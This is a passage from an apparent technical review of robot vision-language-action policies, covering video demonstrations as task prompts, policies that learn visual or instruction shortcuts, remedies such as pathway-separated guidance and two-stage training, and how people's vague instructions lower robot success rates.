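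To measure how much teacher effort the sentence saved, Yu and Mooney fine-tuned the demonstration-only policy on extra demonstrations of each test task. Its success rate rose from 20.8% to 23.4% with 10 demonstrations, 24.6% with 25, 26.1% with 50 and 32.9% with 100. It needed about 50 extra demonstrations per task, or roughly 5,000 in total, to match DeL-TaCo. This estimate is rough because the scores for 10 and 50 demonstrations are less than 3 points apart, so a small change in DeL-TaCo's score would shift it by dozens of demonstrations.

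### ViVLA: recovering the movements from a video

BC-Z's video encoder learned to recognise the task in a video. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*See Once, Then Act*, 2025) trained ViVLA, a vision-language-action model, to work out the movements as well. Its inputs are one video of the task, the robot's camera image and a sentence.

Human videos have no action labels, so the researchers first trained a network to produce a substitute. This network takes two frames a short time apart and encodes the change between them as a few tokens from a vocabulary of 16. The researchers call these tokens a latent action. A second network reconstructs the later frame from the earlier one and the latent action.

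The same tokens should describe the same movement whether a hand or a gripper makes it. To encourage this, training applies a latent action from one recording to a frame from another and generates the resulting image. The first network then has to recover the original tokens from that image.

ViVLA trained on 892,911 pairs, each with a demonstration video and a robot recording of a similar task. It learned to predict both the latent actions in the video and the robot's actions. Most pairs join existing recordings with nearly identical instructions. Chen and colleagues made another 89,736 pairs from 7,421 human videos by reconstructing the scenes in 3D and rendering a robot doing the same task.

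ViVLA was tested on a real robot arm with five unseen tasks: stacking a block, placing a toy car on a basket, beating a drum, pushing a toy, and pouring from a bowl onto a plate. With one human video per task, ViVLA succeeded in 74% of attempts. OpenVLA and UniVLA, which received only sentences, succeeded in 4% and 10%.

Those models also differ from ViVLA in other ways. Chen and colleagues ran a test closer to the BC-Z experiment, removing either the sentence or the video from ViVLA's input. The averages below cover two tasks seen in training and three unseen ones, with ten attempts at each.

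| Signal given to ViVLA | Trained tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 90% | 13% |
| Human video only | 95% | 63% |
| Both | 95% | 70% |

The two signals worked about equally well on trained tasks, but the video did far better on unseen ones, which is the opposite of BC-Z's result. The unseen tasks were different, though. BC-Z's held-out tasks mostly recombined familiar verbs and objects, which a sentence can convey well. A sentence such as "beat the drum" is less useful to a robot that has never learned what movement the words refer to.

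### SimpleICL: what to copy and what to ignore

Because a video shows so much, the robot also has to work out which parts matter. *In-Context Robot Learning Made Simple* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this prompt ambiguity. If a person in a video picks up the cup on the left, the robot could copy the choice of cup, its position, the path of the hand or the grip on the handle.

Li and colleagues settle the question by defining what their model, SimpleICL, should copy and what it should ignore. It should copy the type of action, the choice of object, the order of the steps and where the person grasps the object. It should ignore the object's exact position, the speed and style of the movement, and the background. The model learns these rules from its training data. For example, they pair a human video with a robot recording in which the objects have moved, so copying the position leads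 to the wrong action. In the block example, this training would count against the interpretation "left block on middle block" before the user gave any demonstration.

When the target object was in a different place than in the video, SimpleICL succeeded 79% of the time. A version trained without the pairing succeeded 51% of the time and tended to reach for where the object had been in the video.

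The model followed the order of steps in a video even when its training data showed only one order for each scene. But it copied the grasp reliably only when the data showed people grasping the same object in different ways. With such data, it used the demonstrated grasp on a cup, a tape measure and a roll of tape 82% of the time on average, compared with 49% without it.

SimpleICL compresses the video into 128 tokens and adds them to the text and other inputs of a policy built on a video generation model. Li and colleagues compared it with two policies that take only sentences as instructions, using a real robot on eight unseen tasks, each in three kinds of scene. The tasks included wiping a plate, opening a drawer and pressing a soap dispenser.

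| Policy | Only one task possible | Several tasks possible | Several ways to do the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleICL | 81% | 70% | 68% |
| Fast-WAM (sentence) | 80% | 65% | 42% |
| π0.5 (sentence) | 72% | 47% | 31% |

The video gave almost no advantage over Fast-WAM when the scene allowed only one task. Its advantage was largest in the third kind of scene, where two plates might sit side by side and the robot had to wipe the right one. A precise enough sentence could also identify the plate, so this result partly depends on how carefully someone words the instruction.

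### Whether the gap has closed

Recent results on unseen tasks mostly favour video, but few experiments keep everything else equal. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come close in *Zero-WAM*. They trained two policies on the same 43 simulated tasks, starting from the same pretrained video generation model. On seven unseen tasks, the policy given sentences succeeded 11.0% of the time, and the one given human videos succeeded 36.4% of the time. The shared pretraining removes the main objection to BC-Z's comparison. However, an AI video generator made the "human" videos, and the video policy had an extra training objective that discouraged it from ignoring them.

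Zero-WAM reached 47.0% after further pretraining on robot data and human videos. The researchers also compared it on a real robot with LingBot-VA, a similar model that received detailed written descriptions. The two were close at placing objects in containers, where Zero-WAM succeeded in 16 of 30 attempts and LingBot-VA in 13. Zero-WAM did better at handling three objects in a set order, with 10 successes to 3, and at inserting table legs into the right holes, with 5 successes to 0.

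What a policy can learn also depends on how its training data pairs human videos with robot recordings. BC-Z paired each human video with any robot recording of the same task. The hand and the gripper could take different paths at different speeds, so the encoder mainly learned to identify the task. *Entangle* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used 21,269 pairs in which the person and the robot make matching movements at the same time. For about three quarters of these pairs, an AI video editor replaced the robot's arms with human ones. For the rest, people imitated the robot while watching its recording.

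Their model averaged 83.5 out of 100 on six unseen tasks with a real robot, using video and no sentence. When they trained it on videos of a different attempt at the same task, the average fell to 41.3. The score for wringing a towel dropped from 76 to 7, but the score for arranging blocks dropped only from 92 to 76. A loosely matched video can convey the goal, but precise movements require a closer match.

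In simulation, Xiang and colleagues also trained a version without the video. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on Zero-WAM's seven unseen tasks, compared with 69.5% for the full model. On stacking three blocks, the video raised the success rate from 2% to 70%. On putting bread in a basket, where the scene makes the goal obvious, the version without the video did slightly better, with 93% compared with 90%.

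General-purpose AI models can also use human videos. In *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot in two tasks, picking up a towel and picking up a notebook. When given an instruction and a human video, it succeeded in two of three attempts at each task. When given only the instruction, it failed all three attempts at each.

A video may still not help a robot that lacks the necessary skill. *Any2Act* (2026) makes this point about demonstrations in general, giving soft and jointed objects as examples of what a robot's earlier training may not have covered. In such cases, its researchers first fine-tuned every demonstration-based policy, including their own, on a small set of recordings from the new setting. The policies still received a demonstration at test time to specify the task.

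## Robot models that act on the scene and ignore the instruction

Zero-WAM uses an extra training objective to discourage its policy from ignoring the videos. Policies can also ignore written instructions. If every recording of a closed drawer has the label "open the drawer", a VLA can learn to open any closed drawer it sees, whatever the user asks for. Researchers call this a visual shortcut. The shortcut works on familiar tasks, so it can go unnoticed until someone asks for a different task in the same scene.

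### Why training allows the shortcut

In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on how much a policy can lose by ignoring the instruction. They use conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain one thing remains once another is known. Let v be what the robot sees, ℓ the instruction and a the expert's action. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the scene. It is 0 bits if the scene determines the instruction, and 1 bit if it leaves two equally likely instructions.

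The lowest average loss a policy can reach from the scene alone is H(a | v). With the instruction as well, it is H(a | v, ℓ). The difference is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the instruction helps to predict the action:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ)

Mutual information is symmetrical, so it also equals how much the action reveals about the instruction:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a)

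The last term can't be negative, which gives the limit:

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

If every recording on the block table shows the red block going onto the blue one, the scene alone determines the instruction. H(ℓ | v) is then 0 bits, and a policy that ignores the instruction can match the expert as well as one that uses it.

Now suppose the recordings show four tasks equally often: putting red on blue, putting green on red, building a tower of all three, and pushing all the blocks to one side. H(ℓ | v) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If each task starts with a different movement, a policy without the instruction does best by giving each movement a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits. A policy that uses the instruction can reach a loss of 0. If the tower also starts with red on blue, two of the tasks share their first movement, and using the instruction lowers the loss at that point by only 1.5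 bits.

Even with four tasks per scene, training can give a model little incentive to use the instruction, because the loss averages over every frame of a recording. Once the gripper is above the green block, the image shows which task is under way. If 20 frames out of 200 are ambiguous, ignoring the instruction adds an average of only 0.2 bits per frame to the loss, even though the robot's actions in those 20 frames determine which task it does. The incentive is also weak when most recordings show the same task. If 97 recordings in 100 show red on blue and the other three tasks appear once each, H(ℓ | v) is only 0.24 bits.

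Xu and colleagues argue that training then tends towards the vision-only solution because it is simpler. The inequality shows only that the loss barely penalises this shortcut, so experiments are needed to determine whether a policy takes it.

### Policies trained and tested without instructions

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much standard benchmarks depend on language by training a VLA without instructions. The model succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions.

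They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks in four suites of ten:

| LIBERO suite | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene has one task. The ten Goal tasks share a scene, so a policy that has to guess the task should succeed about one time in ten, and the observed success rate was almost exactly that.

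These results show that most of the scenes are enough on their own to identify the task, but not that a policy trained with instructions ignores its instructions. The 97.4% on Goal suggests that such a policy learns to use them when the scene isn't enough.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, instead tested VLAs trained normally with instructions. They replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx" or a string of random letters, and the arm made nearly the same movement as before. When they put a can of alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing altogether, the arm grasped at the air.

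The nonsense test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a policy with no usable instruction has no better option than to do the scene's usual task. The test doesn't show what the policy would do with a meaningful request for a different task.

LIBERO-PRO includes such requests, and models that scored above 90% on the original tasks scored close to zero on these requests. But Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the benchmark's released code read the instruction from a file name, so the policy received the original instruction while the simulator scored the new task. With this fault corrected, π0.5 averaged 26% on the new tasks and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 averaged 20%, still far below the scores of over 90% that both achieved on the original tasks.

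*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) is a benchmark in which the scene alone doesn't reveal which task to do. It adds 59 tasks to 40 from LIBERO, using the same scenes with the objects in the same places. If a scene has k tasks, a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed at most 1/k of the time on average. With 20 attempts per task, π0.5 succeeded 93.8% of the time on the original tasks and 21.4% on the added ones.

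| What the new instruction changes | Added tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| The place to put it | 13 | 0% |
| The description of where the object is | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

Hou and Zhao conclude that current vision-language-action models (VLAs) largely ignore instructions. A success rate can't establish that, because it doesn't show what the arm did when it failed. The arm may have ignored the new instruction and repeated the scene's usual task, or it may have responded to the instruction by doing some third task.

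### Words that trigger a familiar movement

Several studies from 2026 recorded what the arm did and found that the words of the instruction often do affect it, but in the wrong way. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated coffee-making task with a red object and a blue object, one nearer the top of the scene and the other nearer the bottom. The policies had seen all the objects and positions during training, but the test combined them in new ways. For example, it placed the red object at the top when "red" had always gone with a downward movement in training. The table shows how often each model grasped the right object.

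| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

If a policy ignored the instruction and always grasped the same object, its scores for the two words in each pair would add up to 100%. GR00T-N1.6's scores for the position words added up to 200%, so it was clearly using them. Its scores for the colour words added up to 10%, far below what guessing would give. The word "red" apparently triggered the downward movement it had accompanied in training, regardless of where the red object was. Being-H0.5 tended to grasp the upper object whatever the instruction. π0.5 scored close to what guessing would give and often stopped early, perhaps because the word and the image prompted opposite movements.

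Chen and colleagues ran the π0.5 model 381 times with altered instructions or scenes, and an annotator labelled what it did. It repeated the original task in 200 runs, did another task from its training in 59, and followed the change at least roughly in 101. The remaining runs mixed parts of several tasks or had no recognisable aim. A second annotator labelled 117 of the runs and agreed with the first 91% of the time on whether the behaviour was familiar.

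The best evidence that π0.5 was responding to language is that it switched tasks in some runs when the instruction changed. In one test on the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share a scene, the researchers changed several parts of the instruction at once. The robot carried out a different trained task in 21 of 30 runs. The scene had not changed, so the new words must have caused the switch.

Another test swapped the requested object with a different one and moved the different object 10 centimetres. In all nine runs, the arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position. The policy used the camera to guide its hand, but it still chose the object by where the requested one used to be.

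Chen and colleagues trace this to the recordings. In most of LIBERO, the scene and the instruction each identify the task, and each instruction goes with nearly the same movement every time. A policy can therefore treat the instruction much like a one-hot task ID and recall the matching movement. Because that movement barely changes, the policy loses little by not checking where the object is.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined how words affect π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 internally. They took 10,000 moments from recordings of the Long suite and corrupted each instruction in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions, naming objects not in the scene, and removing the text. They then used activation patching, in which they ran the model on the correct and the corrupted instruction, copied one layer's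 internal values from the correct run into the corrupted one, and measured how much the error in the predicted action changed. A large change means the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the action.

Reversing the directions in an instruction or removing the text had strong effects. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect, and in GR00T N1.7 it mattered about as much as substituting a synonym. A policy that was looking for the named object should react more strongly when that object is missing.

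The results for GR00T N1.7 are more reliable than those for π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi made most of their measurements with a faster approximation of activation patching, which agreed closely with the exact method for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09). The robot never moved in these tests, so they show that words influence the predicted action, but not that they influence it correctly. Wulff and Cangelosi see no conflict between their results and studies that describe VLAs as vision-only, because a policy can react internally to changed words and still succeed from the images alone when the words are missing.

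### Scene shortcuts and instruction shortcuts

When someone moves an object and the arm still goes to the object's old position, the policy may have learned to associate either the scene with its usual task or the instruction with the object's usual place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations with a second test, in which the scene stays the same and the user asks for a different object in it. They recorded where the gripper first closed.

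| What determines the target | Requested object moved | Different object requested in a familiar scene |
|---|---|---|
| The scene alone (scene shortcut) | Its old place | The place where the scene's usual task starts |
| A place recalled from the instruction (instruction shortcut) | Its old place | The place where the requested object was in training |
| The instruction and the scene together | Its new place | Where the requested object is now |

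The researchers tested six vision-language-action models on five tasks from the Object suite. When they moved the object, five models almost always went to its old place, while π0.5 reached the object in 42 of 200 attempts. In the second test, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA took the scene shortcut, while π0, π0-FAST and, in most attempts, π0.5 took the instruction shortcut.

π0.5 seemed to locate the moved object even when it didn't reach for it. Inside the model, the tokens for the object's name attended strongly to the object's new position. To find out whether this information affected the arm, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes from the instruction to the action, one at a time. On the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the instruction, and action tokens then attend to the image. On the direct pathway, action tokens attend to the instruction without going through the image.

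By a stricter count, which left out grasps that a shortcut could explain, the unaltered model reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the grounding pathway reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct pathway raised it to 64. The instruction therefore steered the arm towards the object through the image (the grounding pathway) and towards the object's old place through the direct pathway. In the original scenes, where the object had not been moved, the model still reached it 199 times in 200 with the direct pathway blocked.

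Researchers who describe VLAs as ignoring instructions and those who find instruction shortcuts agree that high scores in familiar scenes don't show that a policy combines the instruction with visual input. Both groups attribute the problem to recordings in which the same scene, sentence and movement keep occurring together.

They disagree about what the policy relies on instead. Lian and colleagues, Hou and Zhao, and Xu and colleagues say it relies on the scene, which suggests that the instruction needs more influence. Chen and colleagues say the instruction already has influence but triggers a fixed behaviour, which suggests that the policy needs to use the scene more.

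The evidence from the six models suggests that each account is right about some VLAs, and both may be right about π0.5. Hou and Zhao found that π0.5 never succeeded when they changed the destination. Chen and colleagues found that it kept doing the original task in all 30 runs when they changed the destination in the Spatial suite. But π0.5 switched tasks in the Goal suite, and in the Object suite it went to the requested object's usual place. The shortcut it takes seems to depend on which part of the instruction changes and which distinctions its training data required.

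### Recording more varied examples

The most obvious remedy is to record several tasks in each scene, which raises H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene. This only helps if the instructions distinguish the tasks, and people often leave out the details needed to do that. Hou and Zhao fine-tuned π0.5 on some of their added tasks, using scripted demonstrations.

| Tasks in the fine-tuning data | Demonstrations | Success before | Success after |
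|---|---|---|---|
| 1 added | 56 | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 added and 1 original | 300 | 0% | 28% |
| 5 added and 40 original | about 2,000 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 added | about 2,400 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 added and 40 original | 4,093 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The success rates are for the added tasks in the training data. The model could reach 90% without using language, since it had only one task to learn. With more tasks, the gains shrank or disappeared, even with about 150 demonstrations per task. Across all 59 added tasks, most of which were not in the fine-tuning data, the two models trained with 40 original tasks scored 22.8% and 20.4%, compared with 21.4% for π0.5 before fine-tuning.

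This result is discouraging, but the experiment was too small to be a fair test of how far the approach could go. Hou and Zhao trained a small set of additional weights on one graphics card, eight examples at a time, and the scores for 16 tasks come from only five attempts per task.

Each new instruction also needs a recording of the right action. An annotator can relabel a photograph of the block table from "red on blue" to "green on red" in seconds, but the recorded movement then no longer matches the instruction. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) describes several ways to obtain the missing actions. Earlier researchers generated them with policies trained on simpler instructions, or joined the recording for one task to the recording for another. The paper's own method uses existing recordings in which the robot performs the required skill.

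Chen and colleagues instead keep the instruction and change the scene so that it requires a different movement, which makes recalling a fixed movement useless. In simulation, they mirror the scene and the arm's path, replay the mirrored movement, and keep it if it succeeds, so nobody has to record new demonstrations. Their equivariant counterfactual training also puts both versions of a demonstration into the same weight update.

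This raised π0.5's success rate from 36% to 59% with objects in swapped positions, and from 21% to 28% on new tasks. On a real robot, a policy trained on 400 demonstrations of a single layout reached objects in new positions and completed the task in 3 of 40 attempts. Spreading the 400 demonstrations over four layouts raised this to 30 of 40, and pairing the examples raised it further to 35. On CALVIN, whose play data already includes the same instructions in different scenes, pairing examples raised the share of completed five-task chains from 58% to 76% without new data.

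The policy also has to be able to tell from the camera images which movement is right. When the researchers mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, the original and mirrored scenes looked too similar on camera, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The method only teaches the policy to follow the parts of an instruction that vary in the training data. All the Spatial instructions involve a bowl, and the policy still picked up the bowl when asked for something else.

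### A penalty for ignoring the instruction

Lian and colleagues leave the data alone and change the loss. Their method rewards actions that fit the instruction better than they fit the scene in general:

log [ π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v) ] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The left side compares the policy's probability for an action with and without the instruction. By Bayes' rule, this equals the right side, which measures how much the action helps someone guess the instruction. In the scene with four equally likely tasks, a movement that fully identifies the task scores log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits, while a policy that ignores the instruction scores 0.

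To estimate these quantities, the method adds 64 special tokens whose internal values are the only input to the action generator. In the vision-only pass through the model, these tokens come before the instruction and can't attend to it. In the other pass, they come after it and can. The loss is lower when the tokens from the vision-only pass make the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does.

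The method raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the real-robot recordings used for training. The special tokens alone account for 2.3 points of that gain. On the 24 RoboCasa tasks, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. When a real robot had to pick up one of four vegetables, the number of successful attempts rose from 71 to 97 out of 120.

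The method needs no new recordings and adds a little computation during training but none when the robot is in use. It can't supply information that the recordings lack. If a scene appears with only one task in the recordings, log p(ℓ | v) is already 0 and no action can earn a reward. Lian and colleagues regard recording more ambiguous scenes as the long-term solution.

### Training the action expert first

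Many VLAs consist of a pretrained vision-language model and an action expert, a smaller network that turns the larger model's output into movements. The action expert usually starts with random weights. Xu and colleagues argue that this leads it to learn the visual shortcut early, and that its errors then damage the larger model's language abilities.

To fix this, they train the action expert in two stages. In the first, half of its layers learn to predict actions from images, with the instruction hidden and the vision-language model frozen. In the second, they add the other half of the layers, reveal the instruction and train the whole model.

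The method deliberately trains a vision-only policy first, so that once the action expert has learned what it can from the images, only the instruction can reduce the loss further. That reduction is still at most H(ℓ | v), so the second stage doesn't increase the incentive to use language. If the method works, it is probably because the action expert no longer has to learn basic movements and language at the same time.

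The cleanest evidence is a simulated pick-and-place test that compared the same model with and without the first stage. Adding the first stage raised the success rate from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects, from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers, and from 34% to 58% with both unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar surroundings. On a real robot with unfamiliar objects, the two-stage model succeeded in 61 of 80 attempts and π0.5 in 36.

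The method uses a large amount of the same kind of data as ordinary VLA training. Xu and colleagues pretrained on four existing collections totaling nearly two million real and simulated recordings, then fine-tuned on 30 demonstrations of each real-world task. A version without the large collections still benefited from the two stages but did much worse with unfamiliar objects.

### Adjusting the attention pathways

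Zhang and colleagues turned their blocking experiment into a correction that needs no training. Each time π0.5 generates an action, their method, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), computes three versions of the movement: the normal one, one without the grounding pathway and one without the direct pathway. If u is the normal movement, u_g the part of it due to grounding and u_d the part due to the direct pathway, the robot carries out

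ũ = u + 5u_g − u_d

This strengthens the pull towards the object the robot sees and removes the pull towards the remembered place. It needs no new data but triples the action expert's computation.

The researchers compared PSG with other remedies on the Object, Goal and Spatial suites of LIBERO-PRO. The scores for the original tasks cover all four LIBERO suites. Like PSG, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG) needs no training, but it strengthens the effect of the whole instruction. RSS also strengthens the effect of language, but it requires training.

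| Method | Original tasks | Objects moved | New request in the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% |
| π0.5 with CAG | 87.7% | 29.6% | 32.1% |
| π0.5 with PSG | 95.2% | 44.7% | 34.3% |
| RSS | 96.6% | 46.1% | 37.1% |
| APT (action expert trained first) | 96.1% | 18.8% | 30.9% |

APT did little better than π0.5 on new requests and worse when objects moved, so its advantage with unfamiliar objects doesn't carry over to this test. Xu and colleagues had reported that APT had a large lead over π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, but π0.5 scored about 1% on new tasks in their comparison, which is what the fault in the benchmark's code would produce.

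The effect of CAG depends on which shortcut a policy takes. When the can of alphabet soup was moved, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 attempts without CAG, but in only 5 of 50 with it. Most of the other attempts with CAG ended at the butter, which was now in the soup's old place. CAG had strengthened the whole instruction, including its learned association with that place.

PSG depends on the policy being able to locate the object. It helped with the soup and the butter, but not with the barbecue sauce, whose name the model barely connected with the right bottle. PSG also reached only half of the objects that were more than 30 centimetres from their usual place. Replacing the model's estimated direction with the true direction raised this to 81%.

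## What people leave out when they instruct a robot

Even a policy that follows its instruction correctly depends on what the instruction contains, and people rarely spell out every step. They say "clear the table", for example, without listing each object and where it goes. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured how much people leave out and how much each kind of omission lowers a robot's success rate.

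### How people word a request

Xu and Wu showed 50 college students videos of a simulated robot arm completing 15 tabletop tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl or sorting food by colour. After each video, the students wrote what they would say to ask another person to do the same task, which produced 750 instructions. The researchers had them imagine addressing a person because people who think they are addressing a robot may become unnaturally literal.

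To compare the instructions, they divided each task into events. An event is one change to one object, and it has three components: an action, an object and a destination or final state. A task with K events therefore has 3K components. Three ratios describe how much of this an instruction makes explicit:

- Coverage is the share of the components that the instruction expresses at all, whether it names them directly or describes them in a way the listener has to resolve by looking at the scene.
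- Groundedness is the share of the components that it names directly.
- Decomposition is the number of events it states separately, divided by K.

Suppose the red, blue and green blocks all have to go into a tray, and the user says "put all the blocks in the tray". There are three events, each with an action, an object and a destination, which makes nine components. "Put" and "the tray" directly name the action and destination of every event, or six components. "All the blocks" covers the three objects, but the listener has to look at the table to find out which they are. Coverage is therefore 9/9, or 1, and groundedness is 6/9, or 0.67. Decomposition is 1/3, or 0.33, because the sentence describes the three events as one. "Clear the table" names none of the nine components, so its coverage and groundedness are both 0.

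The students' instructions became longer as the tasks grew, but much less explicit:

| Events in the task | Average words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 3 or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

For the longest tasks, people still conveyed about three quarters of the components but left the listener to work out which objects they meant and what the separate steps were.

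The number of events only partly explains whether people listed the steps. When no simple rule covered the whole task, 63% of instructions listed them, compared with 12% when a rule such as "all the black items" applied. The only tasks without such a rule involved two objects, a banana and a Rubik's cube, so the study can't show how people describe a long job that has no pattern to summarise.

### What each omission costs the robot

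For the robot study, Xu and Wu used 120 simulated tasks, 56 of them with more than one event, from the benchmark introduced in *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026). They tested three policies: π0.5, π0-FAST and Cosmos3-Edge, which predicts a short video of the future along with its actions. All three had been fine-tuned on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robot arms. A language model wrote several versions of each instruction that differed in what they left out, and each policy attempted each task ten times per condition.

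The baseline was a fully explicit command, which named every action, object and destination one event at a time. With this command, π0.5, the best of the three policies, succeeded only 38.0% of the time, and 23.5% of the time on tasks with several events. The table gives an example of each kind of wording and shows how far π0.5's success fell when the instruction differed from the explicit command in one way.

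| Wording | Example | Explicit command | This wording | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference to resolve from the scene | "Put the yellow fruit in the container" | 38.0% | 35.2% | 2.8 |
| Outcome instead of action | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 38.0% | 33.5% | 4.5 |
| Missing reference | "Put it away" | 38.0% | 26.9% | 11.1 |
| Intent instead of action | "I want the banana out of the way" | 38.0% | 22.8% | 15.2 |
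| Grouped steps | "Put the red and blue blocks in the tray" | 23.5% | 15.9% | 7.6 |
| Collective description | "Put all the blocks in the tray" | 23.5% | 13.1% | 10.4 |

The policy performed fairly well when the words and the camera image together made the action clear. An instruction that the banana should be in the bowl, for example, leaves little doubt about what to do. An intent is harder to act on because the policy must first infer what the finished scene should look like.

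The losses in the last two rows look moderate only because success rates on tasks with several events were already low with the explicit command. Replacing that command with a collective description eliminated 44% of the successes, slightly more than the 40% lost with an intent. The students used collective descriptions in more than half of their instructions for tasks that a rule or purpose could summarise. When an instruction combined an intent with a collective description, as "clear the table" does, π0.5 succeeded less than 5% of the time.

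Xu and Wu also estimated how many points a policy loses for each missing piece of information. Depending on the policy, the loss was 3.6 to 4.8 points for each missing component, 1.0 to 1.6 for each component to be resolved from the scene, and 4.4 to 5.2 for each event that the instruction did not state separately. "Put all the blocks in the tray" leaves three objects to find and merges three events into one, so two events are unstated. The estimated loss is therefore between 3 × 1.0 + 2 × 4.4 = 11.8 points and 3 × 1.6 + 2 × 5.2 = 15.2 points. The same calculation for "clear the table" gives a loss of at least 41 points, but π0.5 could lose only 23.5. So the losses can't simply add up when a request is very vague.

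Some of the loss would happen with any policy, because "Put it away" does not identify a container and the simulator accepts only one result. Yang and colleagues found that π0.5 fell from 28.0% with their default instructions to 15.3% with vague ones. They argue that a policy that understands the task should do about equally well with both, but that standard is fair only when the scene makes the vague wording clear. Testing how often people reach the required result from the same words would show how much of the loss is avoidable. However, π0.5 kept most of its successes when the instruction named neither the object nor the destination, which suggests that in many scenes the task is clear without them.

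### Complete commands, one at a time

The policies were still unreliable when the instructions left nothing out, a problem Xu and Wu call the execution gap. They took the explicit commands for the tasks with several events and changed only how the policy received them. In one condition, it got all the commands at the start. In another, it got them one at a time, and the next arrived when the simulator registered that the current event was complete or its time had run out. The total time allowed was the same.

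All three policies did better with one command at a time. π0-FAST improved the most, from 8.2% to 19.5%. Xu and Wu attribute this to the recordings in DROID, whose commands are mostly short and describe a single event.

Success rose by another 11.8 points for π0.5 and 5.8 for Cosmos3-Edge when the arm opened its gripper and returned to its starting position between commands. Without this reset, each new command begins wherever the last movement left the arm, which may be a position the policy rarely started from in training. The reset is more a test of this explanation than a practical fix, because it takes extra time and can't be used when the robot must keep holding something for the next step.

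The one-at-a-time condition also relied on the simulator to detect when each step was finished. On a real robot, another model would have to detect this from camera images, or a person would have to coach the robot through the steps, as people have done with π0.7.

### What a tabletop simulation can't show

RoboLab ranks four policies in the same order as a benchmark that uses real robots. This is modest evidence, because a random order would match one time in 24. The agreement is also only about which policy is better, so it does not establish that giving π0.5 an intent would lower its score by about 15 points on a real robot.

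The simulated tasks use rigid objects on a table, not cloth, cables or bags, and include few skills that need careful control of force. Yang and colleagues add that their automatic scoring fails for open-ended requests such as "clean up all the laundry", where a person has to judge the result. People are likely to leave the most unsaid in requests like these. Because the simulator checks for a fixed final state, it can't show whether a user would have been happy with a different one. No user was present to point at an object or stop the robot when it reached for the wrong thing.

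### The same request in different words

An instruction can contain all the necessary information and still fail because its wording is unfamiliar. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,092 paraphrases of the instructions in LIBERO's Goal suite, where all the tasks share one scene. The paraphrases changed how the instruction expressed the action, the object or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cooktop" or "could you turn on the stove?"

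Rewording the instructions lowered the success rates of all seven models tested, by between 22.8 and 51.9 percentage points. π0.5 fell from 97.6% to 71.4%, and VLA-Adapter, a smaller model, fell from 98.2% to 46.3%. Changing the names of objects lowered success the most. Indirect requests also lowered it, from an average of 82.7% when the action wording was unchanged to about 48% when the instruction was a question or a hint such as "the stove is still off".

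Kim and colleagues compared the path of the arm in each failed run with the average path in successful runs of the same task. Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures, depending on the model, strayed further from that average than any success had. The researchers conclude that the models had misidentified the task. That is probably true of many runs, but this measure would also count an arm that wandered without any clear aim.

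These losses seem to conflict with Xu and Wu's finding that policies succeed only slightly less often when told "the yellow fruit" instead of "the banana". Differences in training probably explain this. The models in *LIBERO-Para* had been fine-tuned on a small set of tasks, each with a fixed instruction, and were tested on those same tasks, so they could do well by recognising the sentence. The DROID policies had been trained on many more scenes and were tested on tasks they had not been trained on, so memorised sentences were less useful. Their success rates were also lower to begin with, which left less room for a drop.

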